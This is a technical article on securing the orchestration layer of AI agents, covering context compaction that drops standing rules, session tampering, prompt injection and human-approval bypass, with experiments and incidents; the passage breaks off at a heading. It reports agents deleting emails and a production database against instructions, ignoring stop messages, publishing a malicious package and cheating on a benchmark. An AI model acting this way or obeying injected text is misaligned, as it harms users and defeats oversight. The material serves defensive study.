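# Securing the orchestration layer of AI agents: context limits, stored state and human confirmation

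## What the orchestration layer does and what it must protect

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a purchasing system, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model only turns text into more text. Ordinary software around it builds the model's input, stores the conversation, runs the tools and asks people for approval. Engineers call this software the orchestration layer, or the harness.

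A standing rule is an instruction that limits an agent until somebody revokes it. A harness can fail to uphold one in three ways. The rule can drop out of a long conversation, or remain there but have less effect on the model. Someone can alter the records from which the harness rebuilds the conversation. An action can also run without valid human approval. A more capable model may follow rules more reliably, but it cannot tell whether a stored record has changed.

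### A model call starts from nothing

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A conversation seems continuous because the harness resends the earlier messages with each new one. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a since-archived recipe for the company's agent-building kit, describes several ways to do this. A developer can collect the model's outputs in a list and resubmit it with the next input, pass the identifier of the previous response so that OpenAI supplies the history from its own stored state, or let a Session object in the kit store and resend the messages. In all of these arrangements, software outside the model decides what the model receives, but they differ in who holds the record, which matters a good deal for protecting it.

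Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one call. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave the limit as up to 272,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, and warned that unpruned histories and repeated tool results can overwhelm even a window this large.

Each message in the history has a role. The system message holds the operator's instructions, user messages hold what people typed, and assistant messages hold the model's earlier replies. Tool calls and tool results have their own record types. Developers train models to give system messages more weight than the rest. But the harness assigns the roles, so a message's role doesn't prove who wrote it.

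In OpenAI's recipe, for example, the code that condenses old history inserts a user message asking for a summary, which no user wrote, and then an assistant message containing that summary. The invented request is harmless and is meant to keep the transcript flowing naturally. But nothing in the format would distinguish this pair, or one inserted by an intruder, from a real exchange.

### One request through the loop

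Suppose a company's assistant sends email and buys office supplies under two standing rules: it may not send email outside the company's domain, example.com, and it needs human approval for any purchase over $100. An employee asks it to order four headsets and email the confirmation to Dana in accounts. The headsets cost $35 each, so the order comes to $140.

1. Load the session. The harness looks up the session state, meaning everything it keeps about this conversation: messages, pending tool calls, approvals and variables. The session must belong to the person who is asking, and its contents must be what the harness last wrote. Otherwise the employee may land in a colleague's conversation, or the assistant may work from an edited history. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, describe this gap in A2A, a widely adopted protocol through which agents delegate tasks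 to one another. A2A conversations have identifiers but no owners, so any authenticated client with a valid identifier may attach to one, read its history and poison later tasks.

2. Assemble the context. The harness joins the system message, the history, the tool descriptions and any relevant entries from long-term memory, which are records the agent wrote in earlier sessions. Both rules must be present in full, and every message must carry its true role. If the harness has shortened the older history to save space, a rule that stood only there may be gone. The model cannot follow a rule that it did not receive, whatever its training.

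3. Call the model. The request must reach the model that the operator chose and tested. That is less trivial than it sounds, because some systems use a router that picks a model for each request. According to Lotfi and colleagues, crafted input can push a request towards a cheaper model with weaker safety training.

4. Parse the tool call. The reply contains a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments: buy, this supplier, this headset, quantity four. So far it is only text, and nothing happens until the harness acts on it. The harness must establish that the call came from the model's reply in this run, since a call that someone wrote into the submitted history can look identical.

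5. Check permission. Code compares the call with the rules, and it has to use values that the model cannot set. Suppose the model fills in a "total" field and the check relies on that field. A $140 order with a stated total of $95 then goes through. The check should look up the price in the supplier's catalogue and do its own multiplication.

6. Hold for approval. Since $140 is over the limit, the harness saves a checkpoint (a copy of the session state from which it can resume), shows the order to an authorised person and waits, perhaps for hours. The approval must match the call: this supplier, four headsets, $140, this session. If the harness records only that someone said yes, the same yes could release an order for forty headsets at $1,400.

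7. Execute. The purchase must run once, with the arguments the approver saw and with credentials that permit buying and nothing else. A timeout followed by a careless retry can buy the headsets twice.

8. Store the result. The harness appends the call and the supplier's response to the session. The record must state correctly what happened and where each piece of text came from, because it becomes input to the next call. If the harness files the supplier's response under the user role, a sentence from the supplier turns into a request from the employee.

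The loop then returns to assembling the context. The model's second reply calls the email tool, Dana's address passes the domain check, and the third reply gives the employee the order number. This task takes three model calls, and the harness has to supply both rules in each of them. A task with fifty tool calls in a row takes fifty-one model calls, and a correct context early in the task is poor evidence that later ones are correct.

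### Rules in text and rules in code

The company can write its two rules as sentences in the system message. It can also write them as code at the permission step, roughly like this:

```python
def check(call):
    if call.tool == "send_email":
        # recipients includes cc and bcc; compare the whole domain
        inside = all(domain(r) == "example.com" for r in call.recipients)
        return ALLOW if inside else DENY
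    if call.tool == "buy":
        return HOLD if catalogue_total(call.items) > 100 else ALLOW
    return DENY   # unknown tool
```

For a given call and catalogue price, this function returns the same answer however long the conversation is. An instruction in the system message only makes compliance more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the model follows the purchase rule in 999 of every 1,000 cases where it applies. A company with 20,000 such purchases a year should expect about 20 unapproved ones. Someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, of getting at least one unapproved purchase through.

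Developers can believe they have enforced an approval rule in code when the model still decides whether to apply it. For example, the system message may tell the model to ask for approval above $100, while the harness displays an approval dialog whenever the model asks. The dialog is code, but the decision to show it still depends on a text rule. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) suggests that this matters in practice. The company's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, spent twelve months on deployed agents and found that bypassing human approval was the failure it could exploit most consistently. One route was to manipulate approval triggers that fired only with some probability. Microsoft recommends deterministic triggers instead. It reports frequencies in words such as "very high" and gives no counts, so the finding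 is better evidence that the problem should be a priority than of how often it occurs.

Evidence from outside red-team exercises supports the same conclusion. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, compiles a quarterly roundup of AI incidents. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, produced in partnership with OWASP, reports the roundup's lesson from the third quarter of 2026 that prompt restrictions alone cannot reliably contain autonomous agents. The roundup recommends network isolation, narrowly scoped credentials and monitoring, all of which operate outside the model. OWASP (2026) has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, a specification for enforcing controls while an agent runs.

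The sentence in the system message is still useful. Without it, the assistant would keep drafting emails that the check refuses, and might look for another way to send them. Some rules also cannot be coded at all. For example, there is no obvious function for computing whether an email breaks the rule "Do not send anything that would embarrass a customer."

The code rule also has gaps. It covers only the actions that pass through it, so if the assistant also controls a web browser with a logged-in mail account, the domain check on `send_email` protects very little. It also judges each call separately, so three $90 orders all pass even though they total $270. Lotfi and colleagues treat this as the central unsolved problem. They argue that individually permitted actions can together break a limit on the whole run, and that most runtime guards don't keep track of the run. Their vision paper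 argues for enforceable properties over optional guidance but doesn't measure either.

### Accident and attack

A rule that requires approval for purchases can be missing from the context because the harness cut the history or because someone deleted the rule from the stored session. The resulting unapproved purchase looks the same in both cases.

Agents can do plenty of damage without an attacker. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a coding agent at the software company Replit that generated a maintenance task nobody had requested and deleted a production database. In another case from the SC Media account, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in an evaluation came across setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package. The agent published a malicious package to the public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Lotfi and colleagues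 give a hypothetical example in which a clinical agent speeds up several patient discharges. Each discharge is justified, but together they violate the observation window that the care pathway requires.

The best-known attack is prompt injection, in which the agent reads material, such as a web page, document or email, containing text that the model treats as an instruction. Lotfi and colleagues trace the weakness to agents not reliably separating data from instructions. A harness can label a supplier's email as a tool result, but the email and the company's rules still reach the model as one stream of tokens. In the 2025 EchoLeak case, a crafted email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak sensitive context without any action by the user.

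For prompt injection, an attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it. Forging history or tool calls requires the ability to submit requests to the harness, and directly altering a stored session requires write access to the store. If the agent has long-term memory, an attacker can plant a false record without that access, because an injected instruction can lead the agent to write the record itself. The record then persists into later sessions.

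The domain check limits what a successful injection can achieve against the company's assistant. A model that has followed a hostile instruction, like one that has lost the rule, cannot use `send_email` to reach an outside address, but it can still send Dana false information.

The same check often guards against both accidents and attacks, but the two require different testing. A builder can estimate the rate of accidental failures from ordinary traffic. An attacker looks for cases that traffic did not contain, so a low accident rate is weak evidence of resistance to attack. Logs are usually reliable after an accident, but an attacker who could write to the session store may have changed both a rule stored there and the evidence of the change.

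### The published classifications

Two classifications come up often in this field. The first is OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), which numbers its entries ASI01 to ASI10. The current edition is labelled "for 2026" but came out in December 2025. The second is a taxonomy that Microsoft's red team published in April 2025. The team began with failures it had found in the company's own agents, then consulted groups across the firm (Microsoft, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, 2025). Version 2.0 followed in June 2026 and added seven categories.

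The three failures of the harness map onto them only roughly:

| Failure | OWASP agentic list | Microsoft taxonomy, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A rule disappears or loses force | No close entry; ASI06 if an attacker causes it | Session context contamination, if an attacker causes it |
| Someone alters stored or submitted state | ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning; ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Memory poisoning |
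| An action runs without valid approval | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation; ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | Human-in-the-loop bypass |

The failure in the top row, where a harness drops the $100 rule while cleaning up its own history, involves no adversary. Sotiropoulos's one-line definition of ASI06, under the entry's earlier name "Memory & Context Injection", begins with adversaries who plant false knowledge. Microsoft likewise defines session context contamination by an adversary who introduces data early in a session. A team could therefore work through both lists carefully without ever testing whether the harness drops the rule on its own.

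ASI09 is also an imperfect fit. It covers cases where a confident explanation misleads someone into approving something harmful, but nobody is deceived when a harness applies a genuine approval to the wrong purchase. Microsoft's category is broader and includes approvers worn down by too many requests, as well as chains of small steps that never trigger a review. The public record behind these entries is uneven. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists a named incident for ASI06, an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, but none for ASI09.

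OWASP also keeps a companion list for language model applications, which it revised in August 2026. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that few recorded incidents involve it, so the ranking relies on practitioners' judgement. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more tools and permissions than its task needs, ranks third. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, calls it the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly.

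## How context compaction removes safety instructions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She gave it a standing rule, "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails. She sent several messages telling it to stop, but it continued until she killed its processes on the machine. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails by then.

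Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces older conversation history with a shorter version. In a post that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she said the same workflow had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote.

This is Yue's account of the cause, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her. She had some doubts about it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. The agent's later reply to her is weak evidence either way. When she asked whether it remembered her instruction to wait for approval, it said that it did and that it had violated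 it. Taken literally, this means the agent had never lost the instruction, but her question restated it, so a model that had lost it would have just read it again.

The explanation is plausible, though, because she typed the rule into the main chat, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports. OpenClaw also has a memory file whose contents survive compaction, and the agent wrote the rule there after the incident.

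### When compaction runs and what it discards

A harness normally compacts when the history reaches a set fraction of the context window. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the condition as ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the model's limit and α is the chosen fraction. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, compaction starts at 102,400 tokens. If the office assistant from the previous section starts with 6,000 tokens of system message and tool descriptions, and each supplier page it reads adds 4,000, the twenty-fifth page triggers compaction. A developer who tests the assistant on five pages never sees compaction happen, much like Yue with her test inbox.

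Harnesses usually compact the context when it fills 90–95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Some compact much earlier, because models reason less well over very long inputs even when the text still fits. After compaction, the harness sends only the compacted version, so the model no longer receives the discarded information for the rest of the session, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains.

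What the harness discards depends on the method:

| Method | What the harness keeps | A rule typed in the first user message |
|---|---|---|
| Recency truncation | The newest messages, up to a fixed number or length | Disappears once it is older than the cut-off |
| Summary | A model's written account of the history, sometimes with the latest messages | Survives only if the summary restates it |
| Head-and-tail retention | The oldest and newest messages, without the middle | Survives, but a rule given halfway through does not |
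| Clearing of tool results | Messages and tool calls, with a placeholder for each old result | Survives, but a rule that the agent read in a tool result does not |

Coding agents most often compact their context by summarizing it. The harness prompts a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarize the progress so far. It then opens a fresh context containing the system message, that summary and an instruction to continue.

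Clearing tool results is gentler, because tool output makes up much of an agent's history and the agent can often fetch it again. Salle and colleagues tested a version that kept the most recent 40,000 tokens of tool output and ran only if it would free at least 20,000. They combined it with summaries, since the remaining messages would still eventually fill the window. This method is risky for a company whose agent reads its purchasing policy through a file-reading tool, because the policy is then a tool result and can be cleared.

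Some compressors delete individual tokens that they rate as carrying little information. This can reverse a rule, which is worse than losing it. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) describes a compressor that shortened a note about a penicillin allergy and dropped the word "never" from the instruction about prescribing.

*KVMem* (2026) shows why a better summariser cannot solve the problem completely. If a compactor C produces the same summary for two different histories, so that C(H₁) = C(H₂), the model cannot tell from the summary which history it was given. Suppose the employee said "check with me before using a new supplier" in H₁ but not in H₂, and both summaries read "headsets ordered, chairs next". No model, however capable, can then ask permission in the first case and go ahead in the second.

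Any method that shortens text must merge some histories in this way, and so lose some information. It doesn't have to lose rules, since a compactor could in principle merge only histories that contain the same rules. But a summariser has to predict what will matter later, and a rule about suppliers looks unimportant while the agent is busy with something else.

### Violations before and after compaction

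*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents break rules after compaction. Each scenario began with a message setting a rule, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request whose obvious solution would break the rule. The agent responded with a tool call, and ordinary code checked the call's arguments, for example to see whether an email had an outside recipient. None of the tool calls ran.

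Five of the nine rules were company policies that a model would have no reason to follow unless told to, and two of these closely match the example company's rules on outside email and purchases over $100. The other four were safety norms that models often follow without instruction, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

When the rule was visible in the full history, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The 30% figure comes from 189 of the study's 1,323 episodes, because the rest tested six other conditions. In a larger repetition with five of the models, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 31 to 43).

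Chen also ran the requests with no rule, and the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the 30% rate after compaction means that compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek took the forbidden action more often after compaction (16 of 27 episodes, or 59%) than with no rule (10 of 27, or 37%), and Chen concludes that compacting a policy can be worse than never stating it. That may be right, since a summary can present the forbidden request as the pending task, but with so few episodes the difference could easily be chance.

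Almost all the violations happened where the rule had disappeared. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where an independent model judged that it was missing from the compacted history, and in none of the 90 where the model judged that it was still there. Whether a summary still implies a rule is hard to judge. Three other judges agreed with one another only 62–83% of the time, and one of them marked every rule as missing. Still, a simple keyword search produced nearly the same split.

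Deletion of the rule, rather than difficulty with long inputs, caused the violations, at least for histories of about 5,900 tokens. When Chen gave GLM-5.1 an uncompressed history of that length with the rule in place, the model never broke the rule. When Chen gave it a summary with the rule removed, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and restoring the rule brought the rate back to zero. A separate problem is that models can follow a rule less reliably in much longer histories, even when the rule is still present.

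#### Where the rule sits

The effect of compaction depended heavily on where the rule appeared in the context. Using only the company policies, Chen gave three models the same policy in four ways. Compaction added no violations when the policy was in the system message, which the harness preserved. The violation rate rose by 50 points when the policy was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry, and 33 when it was a tool result.

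Preserving the system message protects the example company's two rules, because the company wrote them there. But if an employee tells the assistant "don't order anything else until I've checked the budget", compaction can still remove her instruction because, like Yue's, it is in a user message.

#### Company policies and safety norms

The effect depended just as much on the kind of rule. Compaction raised violations of the five company policies by an average of 50 points, compared with 6 points for the four safety norms. Violations rose by 62 points for the outside-email rule and 43 points for the $100 purchase limit. They did not change for the rules against disclosing a social security number and switching off audit logs.

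Training mostly explains why an agent still follows some safety rules after compaction removes them, but not others. A model trained not to give out social security numbers will refuse whether or not the context contains a rule about it, but a $100 purchase limit exists only in the context. A team that tests its agent after compaction by asking it for secrets could therefore get a perfect score even if the agent has lost the purchase limit.

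### The summariser and the agent

Harnesses usually have one model both write the summary and act on it, which makes it hard to say which job went wrong. Chen separated them by having each of three models work from summaries written by each of the three. These are the violation rates on the five company policies, with 15 episodes in each cell:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
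|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked very safe in the main experiment, but it broke the rules about half the time when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. DeepSeek, the worst performer, became fairly safe when it worked from GLM's summaries. So the summariser causes the failure, and GLM did well in the main experiment because it worked from its own summaries.

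The table doesn't fully support Chen's stronger claim that violations track the summariser and not the agent. With DeepSeek's summaries, switching the agent from DeepSeek to Claude cut violations from 93% to 33%, presumably because Claude is more cautious when it has no instructions, though that caution is a poor substitute for the missing rule.

Replacing the summariser with a cheaper model is therefore a safety change, even if the agent stays the same. The summariser's instructions and settings also affect safety. In Chen's own harness, GLM's summaries kept nearly all the rules, but when Chen used the summarising component of LangMem, a widely available memory library, GLM's violation rate was 70% over 20 runs.

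The compaction method also clearly affected the violation rate. The rate was 38% with recency truncation, 36% with hierarchical compaction, which generally condenses the history in stages, and 26% with plain summaries. Head-and-tail retention produced no violations, but it keeps the oldest message, which contained the rule. It would not have protected a rule given halfway through the session. In AutoGen, a Microsoft agent framework, a component that keeps only recent messages removed the rule every time, and DeepSeek then broke it in all 20 runs.

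When Chen cut the permitted summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main experiment deliberately used a tight word limit, so its 30% figure does not predict what would happen in a harness that allows long summaries.

Chen also tested attackers who control only material that the agent reads. Two fixed attacks led to violations in 26% and 28% of episodes, slightly below the 30% from ordinary compaction, but they affected different models. One raised GLM-5.1's violation rate from 0% to 22%, and the other raised Gemini-3.5-flash's from 4% to 19%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 19% to 0% under both. Chen then searched for the most effective attack on each of three models, again on the company policies only. The violation rates reached 100% for DeepSeek, 85% for GLM and 65% for Claude, so Claude's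 0% against the fixed attacks was not a sign of general resistance. Picking the best attack after seeing the results inflates these rates a little, but a patient attacker can do the same.

### How often rules survive

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's incident. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, tools for listing, reading and deleting emails. They asked it to suggest deletions but to delete nothing until told to. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion.

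In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%). The 37% is close to Chen's 38% for missing rules, but the tasks were so different that this may be a coincidence. In both experiments, most of the agents that lost a rule did not break it, so counting incidents will underestimate how often rules disappear. The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five wordings of the request to continue, so they are probably less informative than 100 independent runs.

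Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because the summary can also change the task. In the session that Wang and colleagues show in detail, the summary changed the task from "suggest deletions" to deleting promotional and spam emails.

Their larger test used "side constraints", their term for user instructions that govern how the agent does a task and keep applying to later turns. The term is close to "standing rule" as used here, but it also covers style preferences. They added 15 such instructions to long conversations, one at a time, and had various compactors shorten the conversations. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived.

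In October 2026, Salle and colleagues reported much more reassuring results from 44 real coding sessions between users and agents where the harness had compacted the context at least once. A model identified 269 constraints that users had stated before compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge from a different model family.

Summaries dropped rules about how to work and what not to touch about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. They lost 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone, compared with 6.2% of feature requirements. Wang and colleagues also found that process constraints were the least likely to survive, although they defined their categories differently.

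#### Why one study found 17% and the other 81%

Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Feature requirements made up 35.7% of the constraints in the real sessions, but side constraints are by definition not part of the main task, so leaving feature requirements out gives a fairer comparison. Overall, 19% of constraints were lost. Feature requirements, with a loss rate of 6.2%, account for about 2.2 percentage points of that (0.357 × 6.2%). The remaining 16.8 points come from the other 64.3% of constraints, which therefore had a loss rate of about 26%. About 74% of these survived, so most of the gap remains.

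The choice of compactor probably explains much of the difference between the tests and the real sessions. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the added rules. GPT-5.4-mini preserved up to 98% of them in one setting and only 6.7% in another. Most of the other compactors were smaller open-weight models. The real sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which uses stronger models.

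On one set of tool-using conversations, rule retention was about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and it fell steadily as the history grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so at 100,000 tokens they had to cover roughly ten times as much material in the same space. The main tests all used the long version of the conversations. They also put the rule in the first message, as far as possible from the request to summarise, and most compactors did better with rules near the end. Users of a coding agent give instructions throughout a session, so some of those instructions will be recent when compaction happens.

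Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software bug reports, paired with the agent runs that resolved them. This checked whether the artificially inserted rules had made the test unfair by having little to do with the conversation's topic. Most compactors did better on the real constraints, but none kept more than 28.6% of them. Natural wording therefore helps, but it doesn't come close to explaining the 81%.

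Repetition seems to be one reason why some constraints survive compaction. While working on real bug reports, the agent sometimes restated a constraint in its own words, which gave the rule a second, more recent place in the history. Even the crude method of keeping only the last five turns then preserved 17.5% of the constraints, compared with at most 0.4% of the artificially inserted ones. A user who corrects an agent several times also repeats the rule, but retention stopped improving after about 30 repetitions.

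Nobody has run both sets of rules through the same compactor, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes. For builders, the results for each category of rule matter more than the overall averages. "Don't touch the production configuration" is a scope exclusion, and even in the more favourable study, a single compaction lost more than a third of scope exclusions. That figure is rough because it comes from only 44 sessions.

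### Asking the summariser to keep the rules

Summarisers often drop rules even when told to preserve them. Salle and colleagues prompted theirs to keep constraints and preferences that should persist, but the summaries omitted many of them. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt aimed specifically at side constraints. It helped, but the summaries still kept fewer than 40% of those constraints in ordinary multi-turn chats.

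Zerhoudi and colleagues went furthest, with an instruction to keep every safety rule word for word. They applied it to 20 sets of configuration files that developers had written for their agents. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to halve the text with Claude Code's compaction command, 53% of the safety rules survived. At a quarter of the original length, 39% survived, and at a tenth, 24% did.

Claude Opus 4.7 kept 45% of the rules when it compacted the history to half its length, slightly less than the 52% kept by gpt-5.4-nano, a much smaller and less capable model. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) also finds that strong models compact poorly when the limit is tight, though it measures whether a model can continue the task, not whether rules survive. After reducing the history to 10% of its length, the models it tested scored between 46.0% and 68.5%.

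The 53% figure warrants some caution because Zerhoudi and colleagues cut overlong outputs to the permitted length before scoring them, so some of the missing rules may have been in the part they removed. On a larger sample of 50 configurations, keeping only the first half of the text preserved 50% of the rules, and keeping only the last half preserved 58%. A model explicitly instructed to save every rule therefore did about as well as simple truncation. The length limit probably caused much of the loss, since models seem unlikely to be that bad at selecting text. But real harnesses have length limits too, and an instruction to keep the rules doesn't guarantee that they fit.

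Wording a rule strongly makes it more likely to survive compaction, but not by much. In the tool-using conversations, calling the instruction an important constraint raised retention from 9% to 22% with one summarising prompt and from 24% to 38% with another. Saying that it applied for the rest of the session helped about as much or less, and combining the two added very little. Pinning, which stores rules outside the compacted history, avoids relying on the summariser to keep them.

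### Repeated compaction

A long task goes through compaction many times, and each summary starts from the one before. In July 2026, the survey *What to Keep, What to Forget* noted that almost nothing measured the effects of this repetition. The measurements now available all show further losses. In Chen's tests, the violation rate rose from 0% before compaction to 78% after four rounds. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of surviving safety rules fell from 53% after one round to 10% after five.

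Salle and colleagues have the most realistic data, from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The task prompt contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appear once, in the first user message. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the summary after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth, 2.41 after the fifteenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

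An average rule had a 69% chance (1 − 0.92/3) of being in the first summary and a 36% chance (1 − 1.93/3) of being in the tenth. The second figure is about fourteen times higher than the 2.6% (0.693^10) expected if every compaction independently kept each rule with a probability of 69%. The observed figure for the configuration files was also higher than the same calculation predicts, at 10% rather than 4% (0.53^5).

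The losses are not independent, probably mainly because some models keep rules far better than others. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules per compaction, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Codex dropped all three in 80% of its summaries, and Opus never did.

Suppose half of the runs use a model that has a 97% chance of keeping a rule at each compaction, and the other half use a model that has a 42% chance. After one compaction, the average survival rate is about 70%. After ten, the second model has lost almost all of its rules, but the first still has 0.97^10 = 74%, so the average is 37%. This almost exactly matches the observed pattern, even though the losses within each model are independent.

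The reported figures for each model are consistent with this. If Opus dropped each rule independently with a probability of 17%, 43% of its summaries would lack at least one rule, which matches what Salle and colleagues found. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation predicts that 20% of summaries would lack all three rules, compared with 25% in the data. Knowing which model wrote a summary therefore helps a lot in predicting whether a rule survives, and also knowing whether the other two rules survived helps only a little more.

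The chance of losing a rule probably also depends on earlier compactions. A rule that survives one summary sits in a short text under a heading such as "Instructions", where the next summariser can easily copy it. The rules that were hardest to keep have already been lost. Both effects would make later losses slower than the first. However, a lost rule will almost never return, because nothing in the later history restates it.

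The two percentages also come from different groups of runs. Across the benchmarks, with the lowest compaction threshold, Opus compacted about five times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and Codex about 28. The average at the tenth compaction therefore gives more weight to the GPT models, which lose more rules starting with the first summary. Part of the increase from 0.92 to 1.93 must come from this change in the mix of models, rather than from runs losing more rules as they go on.

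For these reasons, neither 69% nor 36% is a reliable forecast for any particular agent. The useful number is the share of the builder's own rules that the chosen summariser retains after as many compactions as a real task involves. Compacting less often may not solve the problem. With GPT-5.4, raising the threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens reduced the number of compactions from about 15 to two, but each one condensed a longer history, and Wang and colleagues found that compacting longer histories loses more rules.

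### Lost rules, cheating and task scores

In Salle and colleagues' runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, when the three ProgramBench rules against cheating were still in the context, so the loss of the rules cannot explain why the cheating started. They suggest that cheating might even contribute to the loss of the rules, because an agent taking a forbidden shortcut has little reason to write the prohibition into its summary. The evidence that missing rules cause violations comes instead from the controlled tests by Chen and by Wang and colleagues, which compared behaviour with and without the rule.

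Salle and colleagues showed that task performance doesn't reveal when compaction has removed safety rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every compaction threshold, even though the number of compactions varied several-fold. A coding agent can reread its work files after compaction, but the rules were only in the conversation. An operator who monitored task success would think the agent was working normally even after it had lost two of its three rules.

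Saving the full history to a file before each compaction, and telling the agent where to find it, didn't improve the scores. It may not help much with rules either, since an agent has no reason to look for an instruction it doesn't know is missing. Missing facts are easier to notice when a question calls for them. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a model compressed 2,000 pharmacology facts to about a thirty-seventh of their length and then answered questions about 20 of them. It got 40% right, and for the other 60% it reported that the information was gone. An assistant that has lost the $100 rule gets no such question, so it places the order.

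## How long or crowded histories weaken instructions that are still present

When the office assistant places a $140 order without asking, compaction may have deleted the $100 rule, or the rule may have been in the context word for word and the model didn't follow it. The employee sees the same order either way, but an engineer can tell which happened if the harness logs the exact input of every model call. This is worth checking because a better summariser can help only if compaction deleted the rule.

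Models sometimes break rules in short contexts too, so finding the rule in the log doesn't prove that the long history caused the failure. Researchers have proposed several ways a history could weaken a rule. The rule may be in a bad position, or later text may compete with it. Earlier replies that broke the rule may act as examples, or the model may have too many other requirements to satisfy at once. Most experiments change more than one of these factors at a time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

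### Position and attention

The best-known result comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2024), in which Liu and colleagues asked models questions whose answers appeared somewhere in a long input. As Kutomanov recounts in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), accuracy was highest when the answer was at the very beginning or end and noticeably lower when it was in the middle. Those models are now several generations old. A standing rule also differs from the answer to a question because the model has to apply the rule without being asked about it.

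*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether a rule's position affects compliance in newer models, using 1,650 Claude Code sessions. A configuration file told the agent to start every function it wrote with a certain comment. Compliance was 68% with the rule on line 2 of a 250-line file and 62% with it on line 250, a difference that could be due to chance. Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect. The results rule out position effects larger than about six points, but only within one file that the agent reads at the start of a session. They are weak evidence about how well an agent follows a rule that an employee typed 80,000 tokens ago.

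More text could weaken a rule wherever the rule appears. In a transformer, the design behind these models, each processing step takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a rule is 20 tokens long and each of its tokens gets 50 times the weight of an ordinary token. Among 2,000 other tokens, the rule gets 1,000/(1,000 + 2,000), or about 33% of the weight. Among 100,000 others, it gets 1,000/101,000, or about 1%. Researchers call this attention dilution. It isn't inevitable, since training can teach a model to weight relevant tokens far more heavily, and models compute many such averages in parallel.

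### Prohibitions and positive instructions

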